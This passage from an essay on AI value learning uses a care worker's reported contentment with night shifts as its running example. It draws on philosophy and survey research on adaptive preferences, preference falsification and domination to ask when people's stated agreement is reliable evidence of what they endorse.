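A learner can't estimate the penalty for dissent from the answers alone, because only the sum D + k affects what workers say. A worker with D = 2 who faces no penalty for complaining (k = 0) says "content" exactly as often as a worker with D = −1 who faces a penalty of three units (k = 3).

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour when combined with some planner, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed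 behaviour whatever the reward is.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites here, yet both explain the call. We could tell which she wants if we could inspect her reasoning, or perhaps if we saw her play when she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that play would again require assumptions about how she pursues what she wants.

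When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner together, and show that choosing the simplest pair does not identify the right one. In any reasonable programming language, some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits. For example, the person may value nothing and act as they do regardless, or may value only doing whatever they do. Reversing both parts of the correct pair also adds very little length, and the reversed pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and always acts against their own wishes.

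The argument that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that a full account of human bias needs a great deal of detail and that nobody has found a simple one, but they present this as a conjecture. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might compute it from the person's real goals and biases. Even then, the reversed pair would be only slightly longer, so simplicity would favour the right answer only narrowly, even though the two answers imply opposite actions.

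For speech, the planner's place goes to a *reporting rule*, which turns what a person endorses into what they say. Each of the following pairs would lead the care worker to say "I am content":

| What she endorses | Her reporting rule |
|---|---|
| Working nights | Say what she endorses |
| Working days | Say what her employer wants to hear |
| Neither rota in particular | Say "content" whenever anyone asks |
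| Working days | Say the opposite of what she endorses |

We exclude the last row, the counterpart of the reversed pair, because our beliefs about people make it implausible, not because of anything she said. Asking her whether she really means it doesn't help, because the same reporting rule produces her reply. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that if two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive of messages and reports, but the person prefers a different action in each, then any method that relies on the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer archive of the same kind does not help. The result depends on the records being exactly alike, so it does not show that learning preferences is impossible, but it gives the learner a reason to look for evidence that would differ between the two worlds.

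People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and Armstrong has since proposed a way to build them into a system that combines a person's partial and sometimes conflicting preferences. For the care worker, one such assumption would be that people mostly say what they endorse when they are anonymous and nothing depends on the answer. Another is that her view of the nights stays the same whether or not her employer is listening, so any difference between her private and public answers comes from the reporting rule. With both assumptions, the assistant could compare her private and public answers to estimate how much her employer's presence discourages her from disagreeing. It might also assume that her employer's presence can push her towards "yes" but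 never towards "no", which would let it take a complaint seriously even without a private answer.

Experiments rely on such assumptions too. Because the students were randomly assigned, Braghieri could assume that the two groups held similar views on average, but the data could not show that private answers were the right benchmark. Using them as the benchmark is reasonable for students who fear disapproval. Private answers do not correct for habituation, however, so in the care worker's case the learner needs an assumption about her reflection, such as that she would be a better judge of the nights after a period without them.

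### Conditions that make agreement informative

A "yes" is evidence of endorsement to the extent that people who do not endorse the arrangement would have answered differently. They would do so only if they knew of something better, were able to say so, and answered based on what they think rather than how the question is worded. If they can also leave, their staying is further evidence. A designer can check whether each of these conditions holds.

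The learner needs *known alternatives* because Jeon and colleagues' formula sums over the options the speaker had in mind. Suppose the care worker values nights at 2, days at 4 and unemployment at 0. If she thinks the only alternative to nights is losing her job, she will say she is content with nights about 88% of the time. If she thinks she could have days, she will say so about 12% of the time. An assistant that sees the 88% rate and wrongly believes she had days in mind will conclude that she prefers nights to days.

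Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing the cheaper ones beside them. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packets. The researchers simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds and measured how much worse the robot did than it would have done with the right set of options. The typical mistake made no difference, but one kind did about nine times as much harm, on average, as the next worst. In these cases, the person did not have the best option, and the robot also overlooked options the person did have. At worst, the person had picked the least bad of several poor options, but it was the worst option the robot knew about, so the robot inferred the opposite of the true reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest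 that a robot could check with the person which options they had. The assistant would therefore show her the other rotas before asking about nights, though reading about undisturbed sleep may not tell her much if she hasn't had it for years.

*Cheap dissent* means a small k, where k is the penalty a worker expects for complaining. As k rises, both probabilities in the likelihood ratio approach 1, so the ratio does too. An anonymous survey is no better than a signed one if she believes her manager can trace it. The penalty should also be similar for everyone, since Braghieri's model shows that differences between people destroy information that a listener could otherwise recover. A worker on a temporary visa and one close to retirement may face very different penalties for the same complaint.

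A *usable exit* lets her act on her view without stating it. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between "off" and doing nothing, and infer from it that the person preferred stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. By the same reasoning, leaving the robot running counts as approval only if the person could have reached the switch. For the care worker, the equivalent of reaching the switch may be resigning. If she could move to days at the same pay by ticking a box, the assistant could learn much more from her staying on nights. An employer may allow dissent without exit, by welcoming complaints but never changing a rota, or exit without dissent, by approving every transfer but resenting anyone who explains why they want one.

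*Stability across wordings* guards against answers that the question itself produces. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing only the order of the questions altered how people judged their own values. The assistant could ask one month whether the worker is content with night shifts and another month whether she would like to stop working them. A worker who agrees with everything will say yes to both and contradict herself, so consistent answers rule out that reporting rule, while repeating the first question would not. But a worker who is careful about what her employer hears will also answer consistently, by working out the safe reply to each version, and so will one who has grown used to nights and answers sincerely.

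## How people come to prefer what they are used to

If the care worker has simply grown used to working nights, she will give the same answer in private or when the question is reworded. How much weight that answer deserves then depends on how she came to be content.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour grapes* (1982) made the fox the standard example of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms or changes in response to a narrow set of available options. Wanting things we cannot have is frustrating. According to Elster, a psychological drive relieves this frustration by lowering the value we place on those things, without our choosing or noticing the change. The change also tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. The care worker might stop wanting free weekends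 altogether, although her employer would have given her one a month.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster criticizes the form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he could not have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton separates two problems with the standard. First, if wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, and the standard could not recommend one over another. Second, satisfying an adapted want does not seem good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

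Elster illustrates both problems with the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's satisfaction is 10 before industrialisation and that they want no other way of life. Afterwards it is 6, because their wants have grown faster than their incomes, but they would now rate a return to the old life at 3. A rule based on how people rank the two ways of life gives opposite answers before and after, so it does not settle which is better. A rule that adds up satisfaction favours never industrialising. Elster finds this unacceptable and argues that a gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. Elster admits that this argument has a gap, because some of the frustration may come from exaggerated hopes instead of more ambitious wants, and the two are hard to separate.

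The same difficulty arises in *The American Soldier* (1949), a study that found more frustration about promotion in the services where it was more likely. One explanation is that frequent promotions gave soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that soldiers allowed themselves to want promotion once it became common and fair enough. Similarly, if the care worker's employer opened some day shifts to night staff, they might allow themselves to want day work and complain more about nights. An assistant that aimed to keep reported satisfaction high might then recommend closing those shifts to them again.

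### Other ways to become content

Elster distinguishes adaptation from five other processes that can leave a person wanting what they have. Any of them could explain the care worker's contentment.

| Process | How it works | How she might have come to like nights |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | A lack of options lowers the value of what is missing, without the person choosing this | She stopped wanting days because she could not have them |
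| Learning | Experience shows the person what an option is like | She tried both and found that she likes quiet houses |
| Precommitment | The preference comes first, and the person limits their own options to protect it | She already liked nights and signed a nights-only contract so that she would not drift back to days |
| Character planning | The person deliberately reshapes their own wants | She knew she could not have days and set out to enjoy her free afternoons |
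| Manipulation | Someone else deliberately shapes the person's wants | Her employer set out to make her prefer nights |
| Wishful thinking | The person misjudges the facts, not their value | She wrongly believes that day staff earn less |

Elster separates learning from adaptation by asking whether the change in preference would reverse. A farm labourer who is reluctant to leave the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. Going back to the farm would restore his old preference if he had merely got used to the city, but would not by itself do so if he had learned what city life is like. If he has merely got used to it, his liking for the city is no argument for having moved him, since he would like whichever place he was in. The test is imperfect, because an addiction can be irreversible too, and people sometimes lose a preference they formed by learning. The assistant could still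 use it. If the care worker prefers days after three months of days and prefers nights again after three months of nights, she merely prefers whichever shift she is used to.

Elster would give more weight to people who know both sides of a question, and suggests letting people try alternatives without committing themselves. But he thinks that someone brought up in the city and the countryside in alternate years would have less character, although they would choose between the two with better information.

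In precommitment, people limit their options to suit a preference they already have, so the match between the two is no reason to distrust the preference. But the restriction can later become the reason the preference lasts. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim, and that barrier may eventually sustain feelings that would otherwise have changed. Similarly, the care worker may have chosen a nights-only contract because she liked nights, and may still like them now because of the contract.

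Character planning is the process most easily confused with adaptation, since both start from frustration and end with wants that fit the options. The planner understands the frustration and acts on a second-order desire to want something else. According to Elster, planners usually come to value what they have more highly, while adaptation usually makes people think less of what they lack. A man in an imperfect marriage, for example, might learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him, or he might dwell on the faults of those who did not. This is only a tendency, and Elster concedes that we can generally tell the two processes apart only by how the want was formed.

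### Whether disclosure settles the matter

Elster holds that adaptation undermines autonomy, but he doesn't say what autonomy is. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that without a definition, Elster cannot explain what is wrong with adapting or why planning one's character is better. The fact that adaptation is unconscious doesn't explain it, because hunger and tiredness also arise without our deciding on them. The difference also cannot be that planners act on second-order desires. Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing gave her a second-order desire to be obedient, which suppresses her reluctance to wash the dishes. That desire may itself be an adaptation to a society with few places for independent women.

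Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. *Covert* influences, which can explain a person's preference only while the person is unaware of them, prevent this. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and in the interval people in the audience want some. They think they want it because ice cream is good. The fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour is in a similar position, since he could not go on believing this if he knew that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them. In character planning, people change their own wants deliberately and know why they are changing, so the influence is not covert.

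The cinema could then tell the audience about the advertisements. Colburn accepts that some people would still want ice cream, but says the explanation of their desire must change. Either they have other reasons for wanting it, or they disown the desire and it becomes an unwelcome craving. Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences. Bruckner suspects Colburn of confusing the cause of a preference with its justification, and points out that what first gave someone a preference may differ from what makes them keep it. A person might start wanting ice cream because of an advertisement and go on wanting it because it tastes good.

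Disclosure therefore tests why a person keeps a preference, and there is more reason to count a preference as endorsed if it survives. But the person may still not endorse it. Christman's hypnosis victim and subservient wife could both learn how they came by their desires and still approve of them.

Explaining an adaptive preference to the person who holds it may not change it. Once the audience knows about the hidden advertisements, it can discount them, but the care worker still lacks options after someone has pointed this out. She may agree that she stopped wanting day shifts because she could not have them, and go on not wanting them because wanting them would still be painful. The assistant would learn more from her answer if it explained how she might have adapted while offering her a day shift.

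### In defence of adapting

Bruckner thinks that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. He asks whether a person would endorse a preference if they examined it, rather than how they acquired it. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives a case that supports this approach. Amy's parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Whatever we think of her parents, stopping her from playing would do her real harm.

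In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner adds that the person should reflect on both how the preference arose and what it is for. Amy would have to consider her parents' methods as well as her enjoyment of tennis. This brings the test closer to Christman's, though Bruckner still asks whether she would endorse the preference she now has.

Breakey agrees with much of this defence and argues that the critics of adaptive preferences run different processes together. Five of them could each lead the care worker to turn down day shifts:

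- She wants days but thinks it would be wrong to ask for them, perhaps because her clients need her at night.
- She wants days but is resigned, having learned that nothing she does helps or that her happiness does not count.
- She no longer wants days, because wanting something she could not have was making her unhappy.
- She has decided that days are bad for everyone.
- She still wants days, but has fallen into the habit of thinking only about their drawbacks.

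Breakey calls the third process *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, who held that it is unwise to have desires we are unlikely to fulfil. It is the only one Breakey defends. The fourth is the fox's mistake, a belief about grapes in general that rests only on his failure to reach them. Breakey thinks that Elster's examples mostly fit the fifth, which would explain why such changes reverse so quickly once the option becomes available, with people readily admitting that they always wanted it. Breakey sees the cases of deprivation that Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum discuss as mostly resignation.

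These distinctions matter to a learner because in the first, second and last cases the care worker still wants days. A learner that took her "no" to mean her preference had changed would be wrong about what she wants now as well as what she endorses. Only Hellenistic adaptation replaces the old preference without requiring a mistaken belief about days.

Breakey's defence does not require people to notice that they are adapting. The care worker's longing for day shifts may have faded without her thinking about it, as long as she was aware on some level that she was not getting them and had no reason to expect a change. Colburn would probably want to know whether she could learn how her longing faded and stay content. Breakey answers that she had a good reason to let go of the wish, because she is happier without it. This seems right if she judged her chances correctly. If day shifts were available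 all along, she gave them up needlessly, and Breakey accepts that people would not endorse such a mistaken adaptation on reflection.

Breakey also argues that an adapted preference can govern what happens to the person who holds it, but is a poor basis for distributing opportunities to others. The care worker preferred nights because she could not have days, but a new colleague may be able to have them. The assistant could therefore leave her on nights because of what she said, but should not infer that new staff will like nights or that the company needs no more day shifts. A reward model trained on answers like hers would be prone to make these inferences.

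### Evidence from illness and disability

Researchers have studied adaptation most closely in people whose health has changed. In 1999 Albrecht and Devlieger gave the name "disability paradox" to the finding that many people with disabilities rate their lives far more highly than outsiders expect. They interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* reports that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. Satisfaction was therefore common, though nearly half did not give either answer. The figure cannot show that anyone had adapted, since that would require ratings of the same people over time.

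The gap might arise because patients use the scale differently, for instance by comparing themselves with others their own age. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (2021), a review of research on well-being after severe brain injury, concludes that this happens but cannot be the main explanation. Much of the error seems to come from healthy people, who focus on what a disability would change, overlook what it would not, and underestimate how much people adapt.

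People who have lived with a condition can disagree about how bad it is, depending on whether they still have it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had been given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Surgeons had since reversed it in 100 of them. The researchers measured how bad people thought life with a colostomy was by asking how much of their lifespan they would give up to avoid it. Someone who finds ten years with a colostomy as good as eight years in full health gives life with one a value of 0.8. Former patients gave it a much lower value than current patients did.

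This looks like Elster's reversible preference, in which people value a condition while they have it and value it less once it is gone. But the study compared different people, and those whose colostomies were temporary may have had less time or less reason to adjust. Elster's advice to trust people who have experienced both conditions does not help, because current patients also remember life without a colostomy.

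The former patients may also have remembered their time with a colostomy as worse than it was. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* (2017), about 125 women remembered their condition as significantly worse than they had reported earlier on seven of ten scales. Their average score for managing work and daily activities was 72 out of 100 when first reported, but 41 when recalled. But patients who had received a new hip or knee recalled their earlier health almost as they had reported it before surgery, according to *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* (2018). The care worker's later account of her nights could also be wrong, so the assistant should keep a record of what she says now.

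Adaptation is also less complete than the word "paradox" suggests. For *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (2013), researchers interviewed 44 people with spinal cord injuries three times. The patients expected their rating of their own health to rise by 0.16 between the first and third interviews, but it rose by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (2024), a study of Australians with disabilities, cites earlier findings that some people's well-being declines for a long time after they become disabled. A learner therefore cannot assume that long exposure has made someone content, or that contented people have distorted views.

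People who say they are satisfied may also be describing only the good parts of their lives. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the progressive nerve disease ALS, found that they answered questions about their quality of life by describing the good things they could still experience, without weighing good against bad or comparing their lives with what came before. Such an answer can be accurate without expressing a preference for having the disease over not having it. Similarly, when the care worker says "I am content", she may be describing the good parts of her life working nights without comparing it with a life working days.

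### When calling a preference adaptive is a prejudice

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) against using the idea of adaptive preference to dismiss what disabled people say about their lives. Marsh's *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?* (2019) quotes a passage in which Barnes explains the worry. Most people today think it is common sense that being disabled is less good than not being disabled, but in the 1950s most people thought the same about being gay, and Europeans in the 1200s probably thought the same about being female.

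If a gay man in the 1950s said he was happy, others could have told him he was only making the best of things. They would have assumed his life was bad, concluded that his happiness must be an adaptation, and then set aside his testimony, the best evidence against their assumption. This reasoning is circular, and no amount of happy testimony could correct it. It is also insulting, particularly to people whose word others already discount.

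*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* (2023), a review of 39 studies, makes a similar inference. Adults with Down syndrome rated their lives more highly than the caregivers who answered on their behalf did. The review suggests, as one possible explanation, that these adults' limited range of experience leaves them with little to compare their lives with. But the caregivers could equally have overestimated how much a disability matters, as outsiders usually do. The gap alone does not support the review's explanation, but evidence that people's ratings fall as their experience widens would.

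Barnes's comparison shows that we need evidence of adaptation besides our own low opinion of someone's situation. It leaves open that some people do adapt and that their satisfaction is sometimes unreliable. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. The scheduling assistant should therefore apply the same standard to everyone. If it questions only the night staff's contentment, it has already assumed that nights are worse. Day staff who have never worked nights may also have grown used to what they have.

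Jessica Begon offers a way to act on unfair conditions without questioning anyone's rationality. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to what is good for a person from those that are only a poor guide to what the person is entitled to. A wheelchair user who is happy to stay at home may be right about what is good for them, but the town should still build ramps. Similarly, the employer could offer day shifts to everyone without deciding that the care worker is wrong to be content.

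### Adjustment that leaves an answer reliable

If the assistant cannot infer distortion from the nights themselves, it has to look for signs in how her preferences changed. Elster tentatively proposes one such sign, the reversal of a strict preference between two options when the set of available options changes. Preferences meet his condition for autonomy if no such reversal occurs, though a preference may weaken into indifference, or indifference may turn into a preference. For example, if the fox prefers raspberries to strawberries, giving up on the grapes gives him no reason to start preferring strawberries.

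Suppose the care worker used to prefer early day shifts to late ones, but after years of working nights she says she prefers late ones. Losing access to both day shifts gave her no reason to rank them differently, which suggests that something else caused the reversal. She might have adapted to working nights, or her circumstances might have changed, for example because her child started school, so the assistant would have to ask. An answer that shows no reversal may still be unsound, since people can adapt without reversing any preference.

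The care worker's reasons may be more revealing than her rankings. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) gives the example of a car buyer with a long commute who cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, it makes sense to buy the other one, but not to decide that fuel efficiency matters less, because the commute is as long as ever. The care worker may once have wanted day shifts so that she could have dinner with her children. If they have since left home, that is enough to explain her change of mind. If they still live with her and she now says that those dinners never mattered much, the lack of day shifts has probably changed how much she values the dinners, even though it gave her no reason to value them less.

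The strongest sign Elster offers that a preference is her own is freedom to do otherwise. If she is free to work days, knows it, and still wants nights, necessity is not shaping her preference. But a habit may outlast the constraint that produced it, so the assistant learns less from her choice in the week when day shifts open than from her choice after she has tried them. Where no day shifts exist, Elster suggests a weaker sign. If she wants plenty of other things she cannot have, such as higher pay or clients closer to home, she does not seem to limit her wants to what is possible, so her liking for nights is more likely to be her own.

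How far the assistant can rely on her answer also depends on what the answer is used for. If she has stopped wanting day shifts and is happier for it, "I am content" accurately describes how she feels about nights while days are unavailable, and the assistant has good reason not to move her against her will. The same answer is weak evidence about whether she would take a day shift that opens next month, because she stopped wanting one when none was available. If she is resigned, or has only learned to dwell on the drawbacks of day shifts, her answer is unreliable even about the present, because she still wants one.

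## How unequal power shapes what people say they want

The care worker's employer decides which shifts are open to her and may also read her answer. This power can lead her to hide a wish for day shifts, or to stop wanting them because none are open to her.

### Hiding a preference

The economist Timur Kuran calls it *preference falsification* when people state a preference that differs from the one they privately hold. His book on the subject, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines a private preference as what someone would express "in the absence of social pressures". His earlier article *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini, who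 led the movement against the Shah, was privately telling close associates that the Shah would survive.

In Kuran's model, people weigh their reputation against their integrity when they decide what to say:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Here x is the person's private preference, which Kuran equates with how they would vote in a secret ballot, and y is the preference they state in public. Both lie between 0 and 1. R is what the person gains from being known to hold view y, and it grows with the number of people who publicly hold the same view. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The model leaves out the effect of speaking on the outcome, because one person's statement among many hardly changes it.

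Suppose an employer asks a hundred night staff, by name, whether to keep the permanent night rota (0) or abolish it (1). Each worker has a private preference x between 0 and 1, and publicly gives the answer with the higher R + N. For illustration, let R be five times the share of colleagues who publicly give the same answer, and let N be four times the closeness of the public answer to x. A worker who wants the rota abolished as strongly as possible (x = 1) will say so only if more than 10% of colleagues already do. The threshold is 18% for a worker at x = 0.9 and 42% at x = 0.6.

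If nobody speaks first, all one hundred will say they want to keep the rota, even if they are all at x = 1. If eleven of them then speak out for any reason, the other 89 will follow. An assistant that learned from these statements would first infer that everyone liked nights and later that everyone had changed their mind, although nobody's private preference had changed. It could also make the problem worse by telling staff that 97% of their colleagues are content, since disagreeing would then do more harm to their reputations.

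In the earlier calculation, the penalty for dissent was a fixed number, k. In Kuran's model it depends on what other people are saying, so colleagues' answers are not independent evidence. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's article on the East European revolutions of 1989, adds that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of a successful uprising. The night staff could make the same mistake, each believing that the others are happy and that a day rota is therefore impossible.

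### Estimating what people hide

A *list experiment* lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of harmless items, and the other sees the same list with the sensitive item added. Everyone reports how many items they agree with, but not which ones. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive item.

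Four political scientists used this method in 2015 to test whether Russians were lying to pollsters about supporting Vladimir Putin. They published the study in 2017, and *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) repeated and reassessed it. Each survey covered about 1,600 people. In January 2015, respondents shown a list of three other Russian politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, while those shown the same list with Putin added supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said they did when interviewers asked directly. The gap was not statistically significant, so most of the support seemed sincere.

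The researchers also ran *placebo* lists, in which the added person was someone Russians could safely praise or criticise, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Fear should not distort what people say about Castro, so a gap between the direct answer and the list estimate would suggest a fault in the method. The later surveys showed much larger gaps for Putin, but also for Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The table gives one list estimate for each survey.

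| Person and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from the list | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | −5 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% | −23 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
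| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

*Artificial deflation*, a tendency to undercount the items on a longer list, explains the 2021 figures better than lying does. Without the placebo lists, the figures would suggest that more than a third of Putin's declared supporters were lying, but it is hard to believe that as many Russians were lying about Castro. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, a PONARS Eurasia memo by the same researchers on the 2015 surveys, suggests that deflation could occur because adding a prominent figure makes the others on the list look less attractive. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some falsification. The opposition politician Alexei Navalny may be the clearer case of hidden opinion, because if the lists deflated his support too, he was more popular than Russians were willing to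 say.

Lists can also overstate support. Answering "none" on the longer list reveals that a respondent does not support Putin, so a frightened respondent may say "one" instead. In January 2015, 33% of those who saw Putin on a list with past leaders said they supported exactly one. If all of them really supported none, the estimate of his support would fall to 47%. PONARS Eurasia calls this assumption implausible, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on those answers being truthful.

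An employer could use the method by giving staff a list of job features and asking how many they would like to change, with night duty included on the list for only half of the staff. This would need a large workforce. A survey of 1,600 people that used the method to estimate support for Putin had a margin of error of about ten points either way. With forty night workers, the margin would be more than sixty points, too wide to be useful. The result would also describe only the group, so an assistant could use it to discount staff answers in general but not to tell whether this particular care worker had been sincere.

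Other researchers look for falsification in the pattern of a person's answers. They usually compare answers to sensitive and non-sensitive questions, but Baik and Shen (2025), in *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, point out that researchers choose those questions from their own knowledge of the field, without testing the choice. They propose latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts respondents into types by their answers. This still requires an assumption about which type is hiding something, because a worker who praises everything about her job might be afraid or might just like it.

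### Power that nobody uses

Kuran's model includes rewards and punishments for what people say. The philosopher Philip Pettit has long argued that power matters even when nobody uses it. If he is right, an employer who never punishes complaints may still be unable to trust the answers employees give. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines *domination* as being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a worse one, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do any of these.

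Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire someone for speaking out about the government but lets them speak freely at election time. The employee can say what they like only because the employer allows it. In Pettit's terms, the employee has latitude but not liberty, even if the employer never withdraws that permission.

Pettit's argument is about freedom and does not depend on whether the employee's speech changes. It matters for value learning because people who know someone has such power over them have good reason to be careful about what they say. If the care worker's employer had never needed to threaten her, an assistant that searched her messages for threats would find none. It could learn more by asking what her employer can do after reading a complaint, such as cutting her hours without giving a reason.

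However, domination does not show that an answer is false. Pettit allows that a dominated person may be unaware of the other's power, or may know of it and have the courage to defy it. Someone who is not dominated may still defer, out of timidity or because they want the other person's affection. The care worker's dependence on her employer is therefore a reason to check her answer in some other way, but not a reason to assume she wants the opposite.

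Under Pettit's test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The protection need not be total. Social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to stop a powerful person from using some of their power. An anonymous survey hides the care worker from her employer but leaves the employer's power unchanged. Pettit's test suggests a further remedy, which is a rule that no rota may change because of a survey answer, enforced by someone outside the company. The rule would reduce the employer's power, and she could then put her name to a complaint.

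People under someone else's power may change what they want or try to please whoever holds it. IEET's *Freedom*, an essay on Pettit by the philosopher John Danaher, discusses a prisoner who adapts his preferences to the warden's. He is less frustrated, but it would be odd to say he had become free. Pettit thinks it would be just as odd to say he had freed himself by flattering the warden into leaving him alone. A prisoner who did either would say in a survey that he was content.

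People with money and other job prospects flatter too, not just prisoners and badly paid staff. *Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) examines the harm flattery can do to chief executives when other managers and board members praise them and agree with their opinions. This suggests that people can feel pressure to agree without being desperate. It may be enough that the other person's goodwill is useful.

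### When the wish itself has shrunk

People who hide a wish for long enough may lose it. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's theory, describes how views that nobody dares to voice may eventually stop occurring to people. A new member of the night staff who has never heard a colleague ask for day shifts may not think of asking, in which case she is not falsifying her preferences by staying silent.

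John Stuart Mill described both effects in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Defenders of men's authority over women argued that it did not rest on force, since women accepted it without complaint. Mill replied that many women did complain, in books and in petitions for the vote. He added that nobody could know how many others hid the same aspirations, and that more women would have formed them if they had not been brought up to think such wishes improper for their sex.

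Mill also explained why women complained less often than they had reason to. A wife who complained of ill-treatment usually had to go on living with the man who had ill-treated her, and he was likely to treat her worse for it. But Mill thought men wanted women to submit willingly, not just obey, so they used education to teach girls from their earliest years that a good woman yields to others. A woman's income, social position and pleasures depended on her husband, which made pleasing men seem like the natural aim of her life. If Mill is right, women's agreement to their subordination was partly a product of it and could not be used to justify it.

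The economist Amartya Sen supported this argument with a 1944 survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, which asked people near Calcutta about their health the year after the Bengal famine. The survey appears to be the one published in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949). According to Sen's figures, as reported in the philosophy thesis *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy* (Karavolas, 2017), 45.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", while 2.5% of widows called theirs "ill" and none called it "indifferent". Yet widows were among the worst-off people in Indian society and often lacked basic nutrition. Sen concluded that perceptions alone are a poor measure of how well someone is doing.

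The contrast does not show why the widows answered as they did. They may have expected so little that hunger and tiredness seemed normal. They may have known that they were unwell but thought it unwise to say so, particularly if they depended on relatives who could hear the interview. Or they may have used the words differently from the men, and kept "ill" for people who could not get up. A private interview would help test the second explanation, and a medical examination would show how far their answers differed from their health. Only further questions about what they expected from life could show whether their aspirations had shrunk.

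Karavolas raises another difficulty. The widows seem to have been mistaken about their health, which is different from saying that they preferred to be ill. Similarly, the care worker might tell the assistant that she sleeps well. If a sleep monitor shows that she doesn't, the assistant learns that she is wrong about her sleep, but not which shifts she would choose if she knew.

### Bargains that look like consent

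The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit can deform what people want, so that they do not want things central to a decent life. Her best-known examples come from interviews with Indian women. Jayamma worked in a brick kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She accepted this as the way things were. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her, and thought this was part of a woman's lot.

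On this reading, if an assistant asked Jayamma whether she was satisfied with her pay, a "yes" would be sincere, but the assistant would be recording a preference that unfair conditions at the kiln had helped to create. Her answer would be little evidence of what she would want if her situation were fair.

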